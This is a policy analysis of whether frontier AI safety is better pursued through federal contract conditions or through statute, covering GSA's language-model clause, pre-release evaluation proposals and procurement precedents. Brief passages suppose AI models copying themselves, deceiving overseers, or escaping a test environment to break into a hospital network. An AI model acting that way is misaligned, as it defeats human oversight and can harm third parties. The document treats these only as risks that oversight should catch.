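# Purchasing conditions or direct regulation for frontier AI safety

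## How a contract condition and a regulation each bind a developer

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and American examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A purchasing condition is a safety requirement that a developer must meet to win a federal contract, keep it or be paid under it. Direct regulation is a legal duty that a legislature imposes on every developer within the scope of a law, whether or not the developer sells anything to the government. Some policy groups favour purchasing conditions because an agency can impose a contract term without an act of Congress.

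Contract conditions and regulations impose much the same requirements. The developer or an outside body must test the model for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer must publish a safety framework that commits it in advance to what it will do if a test finds such a capability. It must also protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. It must report incidents to officials, and outside auditors must check whether it does what it has promised.

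Under a hypothetical rule, called the example condition here, a large frontier developer could get federal contracts only if its new models had passed a government safety evaluation before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, already tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. By May 2026 it had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI and had reported more than 40 completed assessments, according to the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*. The government would still have to set a standard for passing. The example condition is broader than an ordinary contract term, since it covers every new model a company releases, not just the one the agency is buying.

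### One purchase, from solicitation to payment

Federal agencies buy most goods and services under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which the government is now rewriting. Agencies began applying the new policies in 2025 through temporary class deviations. A class deviation is an authorised departure from the purchasing rules for a whole group of contracts, which an agency can use before any formal rulemaking. The White House's Office of Management and Budget announced the first proposed rules in June 2026 (OMB, 2026). A second set followed in September, and the law firm Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) lists a final set as still to come.

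Suppose a civilian agency wants a language model to help its staff summarise case files, and the General Services Administration (GSA), the main purchasing agency for civilian federal bodies, runs the purchase. Officials can begin by talking to possible sellers. Part 15 of the *FAR Overhaul* text, which governs negotiated purchases, lets them circulate a draft solicitation and ask for information, though a reply is not an offer and commits nobody. An agency that meant to impose the example condition should announce it at this stage, because a developer would struggle to arrange a pre-release evaluation between the solicitation and the deadline for bids.

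The agency then issues a request for proposals, which describes what it wants to buy and the expected contract terms. The request must state every factor that will affect the award and the relative importance of each. If it does not mention testing, an official who prefers a tested model cannot let that preference decide the award.

An agency can write a safety condition into its request as a pass-or-fail eligibility floor or as a scoring advantage, which Tillipman calls a discriminator. If the request makes a completed evaluation a material requirement, a bid without one has what Part 15 calls a deficiency, and the bidder must cure it or lose. Under a scoring advantage, an untested developer may bid, but a tested one gets a better technical rating or looks less risky. If the tested model costs $12 million and the untested one $9 million, an agency using a floor doesn't get to the point of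 comparing the prices. An agency using a scoring advantage compares them, and may pay the extra $3 million only if it expects benefits that merit the cost.

Tillipman thinks a scoring advantage is often more powerful than a minimum requirement at first, because companies change their behaviour before anyone has announced a mandate, and an agency can turn the advantage into a requirement later. The purchasing rules partly support that forecast. A scoring factor has to allow meaningful differentiation between bids, and it can't do that once every serious bidder has the evaluation. The agency must then either drop the factor or make it a minimum requirement.

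Before it signs, the agency must also determine that the winner is a responsible contractor. Manuel's (2014) report for Congress, *Responsibility Determinations Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation*, treats responsibility as an attribute of the contractor, and price and qualifications as attributes of the offer. Under Part 9 of the *FAR Overhaul* text, the company must show, among other things, that it has adequate money, a satisfactory record of performance and integrity, and the necessary organisation and controls. If there is no clear indication that the company is responsible, the contracting official must reject it.

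The controls include, as appropriate, "safety programs applicable to materials to be produced or services to be performed", and *9.104-1 General standards* (2026), in the codified FAR, uses the same words. An official therefore has some room to ask about a developer's safety testing, but that room looks narrow. The wording ties the safety programme to what is being sold, so it is harder to apply to the developer's handling of another model.

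A floor is checked on the day of the award, so a condition meant to last must also be in a contract clause. A clause can require the developer to put later models through the same evaluation, report incidents, or accept testing while the contract runs. GSA's new clause for language models reserves a right to test during the contract, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Part 9 also provides for first article testing, in which the government or the seller tests a sample before the seller delivers in quantity. The solicitation must state the performance the sample has to reach and, where the government does the testing, the tests it will run. First article testing is a poor fit for AI because its exceptions include products normally sold in the commercial market, and because it covers the item under contract, whereas the example condition covers a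 company's whole line of new models.

A developer can come under a federal requirement without signing a federal contract. Often an integrator or a cloud platform holds the contract and includes the developer's model in its own product. The contract may contain a flow-down, a term that the main contractor must pass on to its subcontractors. The Department of Energy's flow-down for the administration's rules on "unbiased" AI applies to subcontractors at every tier. Even without such a term, Tillipman points out, the main contractor has a strong reason to demand the same promises from its suppliers, since it has to answer for compliance. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) likewise says that under GSA's clause the contractor may be responsible for a third party's model that it does not control.

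Payment is the last stage at which a condition can take effect. Under the Department of Energy's instructions to its contracting officers, compliance with the same AI rules is "material" to eligibility for award and payment, which is important if the seller has broken them.

Some AI purchases skip most of these stages. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) describes "other transaction" agreements, which sit outside the FAR and leave the parties to negotiate their own safeguards and dispute procedure. The Pentagon gave Anthropic one in July 2025, worth up to $200 million. A safety condition written only into the FAR would not apply to such an agreement.

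### What a breach costs the seller

An agency that finds the condition unmet can withhold payment where the contract allows it, stop using the model, or terminate the contract. It can also terminate for convenience, a power few private customers have, which requires no breach. Under a FAR contract, a developer that disputes the decision must typically keep performing during the dispute and claim relief, usually money, afterwards.

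Under Part 9, an official may exclude, or debar, a company if a preponderance of the evidence shows a contract violation serious enough to justify it, such as a wilful failure to perform. The company has 30 days to answer the notice. An exclusion generally lasts no more than three years. It applies across the whole executive branch, as does a proposal to exclude, although agencies may let existing contracts continue.

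Two limits on exclusion affect the example condition. First, agencies may exclude a company only to protect the government, not "for purposes of punishment", so an official could not debar a developer simply to punish it for releasing an untested model. The official would have to establish a cause for exclusion, such as a serious breach of contract, and the developer would then have to show that it is now a responsible supplier and that exclusion is unnecessary. Second, other contractors may still buy commercially available off-the-shelf items from an excluded company, and a standard commercial model may well be such an item.

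A supply chain risk designation is a finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its contracts and subcontracts on security grounds, even if the supplier has not breached a contract. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026.

The heaviest financial exposure may come from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from those who knowingly submit false claims for payment. Damages can reach three times the government's loss. If a developer certifies that all its new models have passed the evaluation and one of them has not, its invoices may rest on a false statement. The statement has to be material, meaning roughly that it bears on the decision to pay, so an agency would take care to use that word beforehand, as the Department of Energy did. A developer can also be excluded if one of its executives knowingly fails to disclose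 credible evidence of a False Claims Act violation.

### The same requirement as a statute

The example condition could instead be written as a law that bars large frontier developers from releasing a new model until it has passed a government safety evaluation. The legislature would have to decide which developers the law covers, and recent bills do this by the amount of computing used to train a model. Utah's HB 286 would have covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, with the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). It died in the state Senate in 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in the US House, uses the same computing threshold. Neither test depends on who the customers are, so a developer that sold only to consumers would owe the same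 duties as the Pentagon's largest supplier.

A regulatory duty begins on the date set in the statute, and some obligations apply only after particular events. Under Utah's HB 286, a large developer would have had to publish a safety plan and report any safety incident to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days. A statute also names an enforcer and sets a penalty, commonly a fine, that applies whether or not the government buys anything from the company. HB 286 would also have let whistleblowers sue.

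Some proposals would allow orders as well as fines. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Internal use, or internal deployment, means running the model inside the company, before selling it or without selling it at all. A buyer can refuse delivery of a model, but that refusal can't prevent internal use because it involves no delivery.

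A developer that objects to a regulation can ask a court to set it aside, and outsiders can usually comment while an agency drafts it. Under a purchasing condition, the usual challenger is a disappointed bidder, who may protest the terms of the solicitation or the award. Tillipman doubts that protests provide enough scrutiny when the standard behind a condition is secret, because a bidder can challenge the visible terms but not necessarily a classified benchmark.

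A regulator has to establish a violation before it can punish one, while a customer can end a contract without giving a reason that would satisfy a court. But a contract binds only those who sign it or accept its terms further down the supply chain. When the government ends the contract, the developer is no longer bound by it and may release its next model untested.

| | Purchasing condition | Direct regulation |
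|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | The government's powers as a buyer, used through the FAR, class deviations and single contracts | A statute, and any rules that an agency makes under it |
| Who is bound | Bidders and contractors, and their suppliers through flow-down | Every developer within the scope of the law |
| When the duty starts | At the bid for a floor, at signature for a clause | On the date in the statute, then at events such as a large training run or an incident |
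| Sanction | Lost award or payment, termination, exclusion, liability for false claims | Fines, and in some bills orders to stop |
| Public visibility | Solicitation terms usually open; scoring, test results and negotiated terms often closed | Text of the law and rules open; test results may be closed |
| How it ends | The contract expires, or the agency terminates it or drops the condition | Repeal, an expiry date in the law, or a court ruling |

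### The position in December 2026

The United States has no federal frontier AI safety statute. Several states have their own AI laws, and Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, describes a continuing dispute over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. A June 2026 executive order provides for a voluntary testing framework in which developers may give the government early access to covered frontier models. A covered model is one that the director of the National Security Agency has designated because of its advanced cyber capabilities. GSA's clause for language models that handle government data is the binding federal instrument closest to a purchasing condition of this kind. It took effect as a class deviation on 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

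## The case for starting with purchasing conditions, and its precedents

The terms that MeriTalk lists for GSA's clause do not include safety clearance before release. Five months before the clause took effect, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposed such a condition in a letter to President Trump dated 11 May 2026. Under its proposal, agencies would withhold contracts from large frontier developers until the government had evaluated their models and given permission to release them. The letter was a response to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could make complex cyberattacks easier and quicker, according to Godoy's Reuters report, *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. The example condition takes its details from ARI's proposal.

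### The example condition in detail

ARI would apply the condition to companies, not individual models, because much of the ability of today's systems comes from computing power and from scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools or work through long tasks. A threshold based only on the trained model could soon go out of date. ARI would therefore cover any developer that has spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past 12 months, or that develops frontier models and earns at least $500 million a year from AI products and services.

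A start-up that spent $120 million on training would be covered before it had sold anything, whereas a software company earning $600 million from products built on another firm's model would not. ARI would count affiliates' training spending together, so a company could not avoid the rules by splitting a $150 million training budget between two subsidiaries. A dollar threshold is still an imperfect measure because computing gets cheaper, so more capable models will fall below it each year unless someone revises it.

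The evaluation would cover at least cyber capabilities and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. ARI suggests areas that officials might add later, including a model's ability to copy itself, deceive its overseers or run influence operations. CAISI would supply the methods and technical expertise until Congress created a dedicated agency, and the Energy Department's National Laboratories might help.

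To stay eligible for contracts, a developer would have to complete the evaluation and receive what ARI calls "a greenlight for release". The second requirement is important because a company can already complete an evaluation under its voluntary agreement with CAISI, whatever the result. Godoy's report describes the proposal more bluntly, as requiring companies to pass. ARI does not specify who would give permission or what test result would justify refusing it. Those are the hardest parts of the condition to write, because a developer that wanted to keep selling to the government could not release a finished model to anyone if permission were refused.

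Trump signed an executive order the following month that stopped well short of this. According to Tillipman, its section on frontier models states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting regime. For a company that depends on federal contracts, the example condition would come close to a licence. Tillipman argues that agencies do not need licensing authority to decide what they will buy.

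### Why its supporters start with contracts

The case for beginning with contracts combines several claims, and no single author makes all of them. ARI emphasizes speed, presenting contract conditions, alongside new test methods and compulsory reporting, as a way to make oversight "immediately enforceable". Tillipman describes three ways a voluntary evaluation could become mandatory. Congress can pass a law about what agencies may buy. The president can issue an order, which OMB and the agencies then turn into memoranda, purchasing rules and class deviations. A single agency can also build the evaluation into its own solicitations without a government-wide rule. Each pathway is less formal and less visible to outsiders than the one before.

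A president or an agency can set purchasing conditions without new legislation. The administration's rules on "unbiased" AI began with an executive order, which led to an OMB memorandum and then to a Department of Energy clause. How far a president may go this way is a separate legal question. GSA's clause shows how fast an agency can move. According to FedScoop, GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer of 2026 and then let contracting officers use the clause even before its effective date. GSA can also rescind the clause without Congress.

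Speed is of little use unless developers care about the contracts, and Tillipman argues that they do. The main frontier developers already supply the government and want more of its business, and contractors in general lobby, protest and sue over terms but seldom walk away. She cites the reaction to the June order, which OpenAI promised to follow within days and Anthropic praised. As she partly concedes, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody had yet written the framework's terms and the companies expected to help write them. A developer might readily accept a test it is helping to design but refuse one that could block a release. The contracts' influence on a developer depends on the share of its revenue they provide.

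Tillipman points out that purchasing officials usually have neither the technical staff nor the classified threat information to judge a frontier model's cyber capabilities. With one central test, they would not each have to try. Schoemaker (2024), in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws the same lesson from defence purchasing. The Pentagon found it unrealistic to expect every office to have people who could assess a supplier's cybersecurity, so it gave the job to a specialist centre. A similar arrangement for AI began in March 2026, when CAISI agreed to support evaluations for USAi, GSA's platform on which agencies try out and adopt AI tools. The case for central testing is the best-supported part of the argument, though it assumes that CAISI has the staff for the work. Tillipman also sees a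 risk in giving one office early access to every frontier model. She proposes that CAISI publish a common method, let accredited outside assessors do much of the testing, and keep only the threat details secret.

Supporters then expect the requirement to spread beyond the government. Schoemaker says that companies which build a process to satisfy federal buyers often extend it to their commercial business, and that federal purchasing has made the government's cybersecurity framework a "de facto standard" around the world. The evidence for the second claim is thin. He takes the phrase from a summary of replies to a public consultation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the framework for voluntary use, so companies may have adopted it because it was useful. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) say that defence purchasing shapes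 the practice of foreign suppliers as well as American ones. They suggest that AI buyers could require sellers to meet set risk benchmarks, much as medical device makers must show regulators that a new device is equivalent to one already on sale. They also note that the cost of compliance can keep smaller firms out, which is one reason for ARI's high thresholds.

Finally, purchasing practice is supposed to become law. Tillipman describes a life cycle in which officials set up a central risk framework as policy, agencies start to treat it as an entry requirement, and Congress or the rule-writers then make it binding. She describes this cycle more than she recommends it, since a framework with classified tests could become binding in the same way.

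Earlier proposals were more modest than ARI's, which asks for control over models that the government may never buy. In *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2021, Leila Doty and Lauren Sarkesian argued that better purchasing standards could push the largest technology companies towards better practice, but they were writing about tools that agencies themselves use, such as facial recognition. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights group, took up purchasing rules for the government's own use of AI in *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* (Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird, 2024).

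### Accessibility, cloud services and defence contractors

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Congress added it in 1986 without a means of enforcement and rewrote it in 1998. The requirement began to apply to federal purchases in June 2001.

Tillipman regards Section 508 as the model for how purchasing conditions spread. Sellers had to document how far their products met the standard, and other public bodies and large companies began asking for the same document. Sellers then found it cheaper to make one accessible product than to keep separate federal and commercial lines. This account is plausible, and it fits AI well because a developer would rather maintain one model than two. But Tillipman gives no figures for the effect, and some private buyers had their own reasons to want accessible software,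 including disability law. Congress also created Section 508 by statute, so it is not a precedent for acting without one.

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is a closer match. It is meant to give agencies one shared security authorisation for a cloud service, so that each agency does not repeat the analysis. OMB created it by memorandum in December 2011, and it soon became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to the government. Congress wrote it into law in the FedRAMP Authorization Act of December 2022. This is good evidence for the central test and for hardening, but weak evidence about private buyers, because a cloud company with no federal customers has no obligations under the Act.

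The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's security programme for its contractors, took longer and went less smoothly. It goes back to a 2010 executive order on controlled unclassified information, which is government information that is sensitive but not secret. By 2017 defence suppliers had to meet federal security standards for such information, but they could certify their own compliance. In 2019 auditors examined nine contractors and found many required controls missing, including some of the most basic.

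The Pentagon responded by proposing that outside assessors inspect suppliers before any contract award. Suppliers and some officials objected to the cost and to private firms deciding who could bid. According to Schoemaker, the Pentagon received about 850 public comments and cut the number of suppliers needing an outside assessment from 221,286 to 78,085. An assessment with certification would cost a company roughly $37,000 a year, compared with $14,300 for a self-assessment. The contract clause on certification took effect in November 2025, fifteen years after the executive order.

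Schoemaker reports that in a 2022 survey of 300 defence suppliers, 70 percent rated themselves compliant, but 13 percent met the minimum requirements. By then a contract term had been in force for five years, and suppliers who broke it risked losing payment and future business. If most suppliers in a market that depends on the Pentagon did not do what their contracts required, an AI company's promise to do safety testing would need checking too.

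The example condition avoids part of this problem, because the government or its assessors would run the test themselves and only a handful of developers would meet ARI's thresholds. This resembles FedRAMP, where Schoemaker thinks outside auditors have worked well partly because there are fewer audits and the government keeps the final decision. But FedRAMP assessors examine a service that the government plans to use. The example condition covers everything a developer releases, and checking that no new model was released untested means checking the company itself, which is what made CMMC so contentious.

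### Energy-saving computers

The quickest results came from a simpler product. In 1992 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched Energy Star, a voluntary label for computers and monitors that switched to a low-power "sleep" state when idle. Manufacturers had told the agency that customers were not asking for such machines. According to ENERGY STAR's *Product Retrospective* (2012), one company had considered adding low-power states until its own marketing department advised against it.

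In April 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computer equipment labelled as energy-efficient. Like supporters of AI purchasing conditions now, he argued that government buying would help spread the standard through the market. As the world's largest buyer of computers, the government could "greatly accelerate" the move to efficient machines (Federal Register, *Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment*, 1993). The EPA had put federal spending on computer hardware and software at more than $4.1 billion in a single year. According to *Specifying energy efficiency to stimulate the market*, the order applied to all federal purchases of personal computers, monitors and associated printers after 18 October 1993, which gave sellers six months to prepare.

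By the end of 1994 more than 2,000 models, including printers, had qualified for the label, and every major manufacturer was taking part. *Using Government Purchasing Power to Reduce Equipment Standby Power* (Harris, Bartholomew and colleagues) reports that manufacturers rushed to modify their products because they feared losing federal sales, or falling behind with the private buyers they expected to follow the government's lead. In 2005, twelve years after Clinton's order, Congress used the Energy Policy Act to require federal agencies to buy efficient products, and the FAR now includes that requirement, according to *Product Purchasing and Computer Power Management for Federal Agencies*.

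The speed is impressive, but the evidence is a count of models after the order, with no comparison group, from the agency that ran the label. Some of those 2,000 models would have appeared anyway, because laptops already had sleep circuits to save their batteries and most of the technical obstacles were gone by 1992. Offices that bought efficient computers also did not always use them efficiently. A later ENERGY STAR account found power saving switched on in about 95 percent of office monitors but only 25 percent of office desktops.

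In 2001 President Bush used the same method to reduce standby power, the electricity that devices draw when they are switched off or idle. He directed agencies to buy products that used no more than one watt in standby where possible. Harris and colleagues estimated that after five years the order would save federal agencies about 230 gigawatt-hours a year and American consumers as a whole nearly 4,000. They wrote after only 18 months of experience, so the larger figure is a forecast of how far the effect would spread. They also estimated that compliance would cost a dollar or less per device. Few manufacturers would build a second version for other buyers to save a dollar. A frontier developer whose model failed its evaluation might have to delay a release or retrain the model, so it would have a much stronger motive to avoid the rule.

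Another branch of federal green purchasing did badly over the same years. Congress told agencies in 1976 to set up programmes for buying products made with recycled materials, but according to FindLaw's *Buying Green*, little came of what became known as environmentally preferable purchasing until 2002. The label scheme probably did better because a purchasing official in 1994 only had to look for a label on the box, and the label already existed when the order took effect. The example condition would need a test, a pass mark and a public list of cleared models before an official could apply it as easily.

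### What green building shows about spread

Unlike the federal cases, *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) includes a comparison with places that had no purchasing rule. It covers 735 California cities from 2001 to 2008, when some cities began requiring new municipal buildings to meet the LEED standard, a rating system run by the non-profit US Green Building Council. Simcoe and Toffel wanted to know whether private builders followed the government's example when nothing obliged them to, so they left cities that also imposed green rules on private builders out of the main comparison.

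Simcoe and Toffel matched 26 cities that had such a policy with 180 that did not, based on population and the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a stand-in for green attitudes. Private builders in the cities with a policy registered about 2.1 more LEED projects a year, which the paper estimates is 30 percent of the average total for the period. Cities that only bordered one with a policy saw a smaller rise of about 12 percent. When Simcoe and Toffel compared the same cities before and after the policy, the effect in the adopting cities was still positive but no longer statistically significant, while the effect in the neighbouring cities held up. The spillover is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

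The study's preferred explanation is a deadlock in the market. Builders hesitated to order green buildings because few architects and contractors knew the LEED standard, and those professionals hesitated to learn it because few builders wanted it. A city that committed to LEED guaranteed some demand. The number of accredited professionals rose by about 22 percent in the adopting cities, although that estimate is only weakly significant. The effect was no larger in cities with greener residents, which suggests that the policy did more than remind people of something they already wanted.

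AI safety testing may have a similar deadlock. Outside evaluators have little reason to invest in test facilities while few customers require evaluations, and customers cannot easily require evaluations while evaluators are scarce. ARI asks the Commerce Department to explore what a market for third-party verification would need. Steady federal demand might help create that market, and private hospitals or banks could then hire the same evaluators.

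Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their result where the government buys only a small share of the product or where buyers get few direct benefits, and both warnings matter for AI. In construction, they cite an estimate that government accounts for 26 percent of spending on maintenance and repair, and owners of LEED buildings benefit directly through higher rents. A company that buys a language model gains from knowing that it is accurate and keeps data private, but gains much less from knowing that it will not help a stranger make a pathogen, because the harm would fall on other people. Private buyers may therefore copy federal terms on data and reliability but not those aimed at preventing catastrophe.

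The example condition partly avoids this weakness. Under Section 508, FedRAMP and Energy Star, the government set terms for what it bought, and any wider effect depended on other buyers or on the seller's convenience. CMMC applies to contractors' own systems, but only those that handle government information. Under the example condition, a developer that wants federal contracts must test its consumer models too, even if no private customer asks for it. The contract itself therefore requires the wider effect, but none of these precedents shows a government successfully making such a demand.

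| Precedent | First policy | Binding rule | Years between | Evidence of effect on the private market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 508 (accessible technology) | Statute of 1986, without enforcement | Federal purchasing duty, June 2001 | 15 | Tillipman's description, no figures |
| FedRAMP (cloud security) | OMB memorandum, December 2011 | Statute, December 2022 | 11 | None beyond sales to government |
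| CMMC (defence contractors' cybersecurity) | Executive order, 2010 | Certification clause, from November 2025 | 15 | None; poor compliance among suppliers themselves |
| Energy Star computers | Voluntary label, 1992 | Presidential order in force October 1993; statute 2005 | 1 to the order, 13 to the statute | Over 2,000 qualifying models by the end of 1994, no comparison group |
| California cities' green building | City policies, mostly in the 2000s | Statewide green building policy, August 2009 | Varies by city | About 30 percent more private LEED registrations; not significant in the before-and-after test |

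### A first step or a replacement

ARI wants legislation as well as the example condition. In the same letter Carson, its president, calls an executive order "a necessary first step" and urges Trump to work with Congress to put the whole regime into statute, because the next administration could easily reverse a temporary order. ARI wants a permanent office in the Commerce Department with power to impose civil penalties and to refer deliberate violations to the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department. Tomei and colleagues likewise argue that four market mechanisms (purchasing, insurance, auditing and investors' due diligence) should work alongside regulation.

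ARI also asks for measures that do not depend on a sale. It would use Title VII of the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry, to make developers report on cyber and weapons risks. It wants developers to report incidents whether or not they have released the model. Because unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, ARI concludes that checks before release are necessary but not sufficient.

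The second step in this sequence may never come. Tillipman observes that, for a company, agreeing to a voluntary regime is "also the best argument against a mandatory one". Developers could use a purchasing condition in the same way, telling Congress that the government already tests their models and refuses to buy the unsafe ones, even if the pass mark was low. Simcoe and Toffel, writing about green purchasing, raise the related possibility that private buyers may do less once they believe the government is doing enough. They add that an official standard with a sharp cutoff can draw suppliers towards the minimum, especially if the firms behind the standard wanted to head off stricter rules. Both risks are theoretical, and they do not test them.

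Some of the history supports the worry. Harris and colleagues describe the 2001 standby order as a deliberate choice of government purchasing over regulation or incentives. In the years before it, manufacturers had moved from hostility to an active interest in reducing standby power, but through voluntary action in place of regulation. Suppliers used the CMMC rulemaking process to shrink a purchasing condition by almost two-thirds. When Congress wrote these programmes into law, the FedRAMP Authorization Act and the purchasing section of the Energy Policy Act governed what agencies may or must buy, and did not cover companies that sell only to the public.

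In other cases, buying rules did not prevent regulation. California's statewide green building policy came into force in August 2009, after dozens of its cities had adopted rules for their own buildings and some had extended them to private construction. Legislators proposed mandatory standby standards in 2002, a year after Bush's order, and in 2007 Congress directed the Department of Energy to include standby power in its efficiency standards for consumer products. Pentagon contracts already required suppliers to report cybersecurity incidents when Congress passed a law in 2022 on incident reporting for critical infrastructure. It is harder to say whether the buying rules delayed or hastened regulation, since nobody can observe what legislators would have done without them.

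The premise that practice becomes law is therefore true in a narrower sense than supporters of the example condition need. Purchasing programmes tend to last and become firmer, but extending their standards to companies that did not sell to the government took a separate decision by legislators. Where legislators made that decision, a purchasing programme could at least have shown that the standard was workable. A condition on AI contracts could likewise show Congress that its standard is workable, if officials published the results.

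ARI proposes a public catalogue of evaluation methods and findings, with exceptions for trade secrets and dangerous details, and annual reports and audits by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress. But a week after Trump signed the June order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the order, according to Tillipman. If the results stay secret, members of Congress will have to decide whether a statute is needed without knowing how many models failed, if any.

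## What federal AI purchasing asks of developers now

Members of Congress may not see CAISI's test results, but they can read the terms on which GSA buys AI. GSA issued its clause for language models, GSAR 552.239-7001, on 28 September 2026 in its own supplement to the FAR. The clause is titled "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems", and the word "data" was a late addition to the title.

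According to Holland & Knight (2026), GSA circulated a version of the clause in January and another in March. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft dated February, would have put the clause into every solicitation and contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". The March version also banned components made, developed or controlled by non-US entities, according to Mondaq (2026). ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) reports that it would also have given the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI for any lawful purpose. After heavy criticism from industry, GSA published a revised draft in June, and the final clause is narrower still. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes the June draft as a set of requirements on data protection, intellectual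 property and ethical AI development for contractors whose models process government data.

### When the clause applies

The clause applies only if GSA is buying a system in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists chatbots, generative assistants, agentic systems and document tools built on language models as examples.

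The clause does not apply if a contractor uses a model only for its own back-office work, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. It also does not apply if the model is incidental to the product. A contract for a model to summarise an agency's case files would therefore trigger the clause. A consulting firm that used the same model to prepare its invoices would not, even if some government data passed through the model. The June draft would have applied whenever a language model processed government data, which could have covered the consulting firm too.

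The clause governs GSA's own purchasing, but it also affects other agencies that order through contracts GSA has negotiated. The largest group of these contracts is the Federal Supply Schedule. GSA said it would add the clause there by updating its solicitations and modifying existing contracts in bulk. According to Wiley's alert, the first update is planned for 6 November. The clause does not cover Pentagon agreements made outside the FAR, like the one Anthropic received in 2025.

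Where the clause applies, it overrides any conflicting terms of service or company policy. Mondaq expects suppliers to keep objecting, since many had planned to sell to the government on their ordinary commercial terms. The clause also affects safety, because frontier developers use their own terms to forbid certain dangerous uses, and a government contract can override those restrictions as well as add new ones.

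### Duties attached to government data

Government data consists of what officials, or people acting on their behalf, put into the model and what the model produces in response. It does not include metadata and logs. The clause also defines "government usage context" as records created by the government's use of the model that reveal how the government works or what it is doing. For example, if a developer's records showed that one office had suddenly asked hundreds of questions about a single company, an outsider might infer an investigation. Tillipman had proposed a similar test in July, and FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* reports that she was pleased with the result.

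A contractor may not use government data to train or improve its models unless the contract expressly allows it, and it may not use the data for advertising or sell it to third parties. It must encrypt the data in transmission and keep it logically separate from other customers' data. It may hold the data only on agreed premises or in FedRAMP-authorised services, unless the contracting officer agrees otherwise in writing.

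The contractor must also let the agency switch suppliers by supporting the export of government data in open or standard formats that another supplier's system can read. When the contract ends, it must permanently delete the data and anything custom-built for the government, including backups and the weights of any model fine-tuned on the data, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise. The developer keeps its underlying model and may keep general improvements that do not derive from government data or reveal it.

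To limit foreign influence, contractors must, as far as they can, use systems that are developed and run in the United States and protected against foreign control and foreign orders to disclose government data. This requirement replaces the ban in the March draft. Contractors must also disclose, after due diligence, whether anyone has modified or configured the model to meet a foreign government's request or requirements. That wording seems broad enough to cover a model a developer adjusted to comply with European AI law, although a contracting officer might read it more narrowly.

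Subcontractors take on these duties only if they handle government data while designing, developing, deploying, operating or monitoring the AI. The June draft had instead assigned obligations to each of four roles in the supply chain. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued over the summer that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA moved in that direction. If an integrator downloads a model with public weights and runs it on its own servers, the company that trained the model never sees the government data, so these duties would probably not apply to that company.

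The integrator still has to satisfy the foreign-control terms, but it does not have to pass them on for a fully open model, meaning one whose developer has published the training data and code as well as the weights. Models with only public weights do not qualify for this exception.

### Notices, oversight and the right to stop

A contractor must give 30 calendar days' written notice before a material change, such as adding or replacing a language model. When a provider announces that it will retire a model, the contractor has five business days to tell the agency and must make best efforts to offer the successor. Legal 500 points out that contractors building on another company's model will depend on that company for this information, and advises them to include a duty to share it in their supplier agreements.

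The notice requirement closest to frontier safety gives the contractor seven calendar days to report a material change that materially increases bias, weakens "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints", or makes the model less truthful or effective. A developer that made its model more willing to help with hacking would probably have to tell its federal customers, but it would not have to reverse the change or tell anyone else.

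A contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of having actual knowledge of it. The 72-hour deadline also applies to a security incident that affects a model used under the contract and may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. After an incident, the contractor must send daily updates until it has resolved the problem, and must preserve the evidence for 90 days. Reports it already files under FedRAMP or with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can count if they contain substantially the same information and the contracting officer gets them at the same time.

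GSA also narrowed the trigger for incident reports. The June draft covered any incident affecting any contractor or third party that handled government data, whether or not that data was at risk. Under the final text, a developer whose unreleased model escaped from a test environment and broke into a hospital's network would not have to report the incident to GSA if the model played no part in a federal contract and no government data was at risk.

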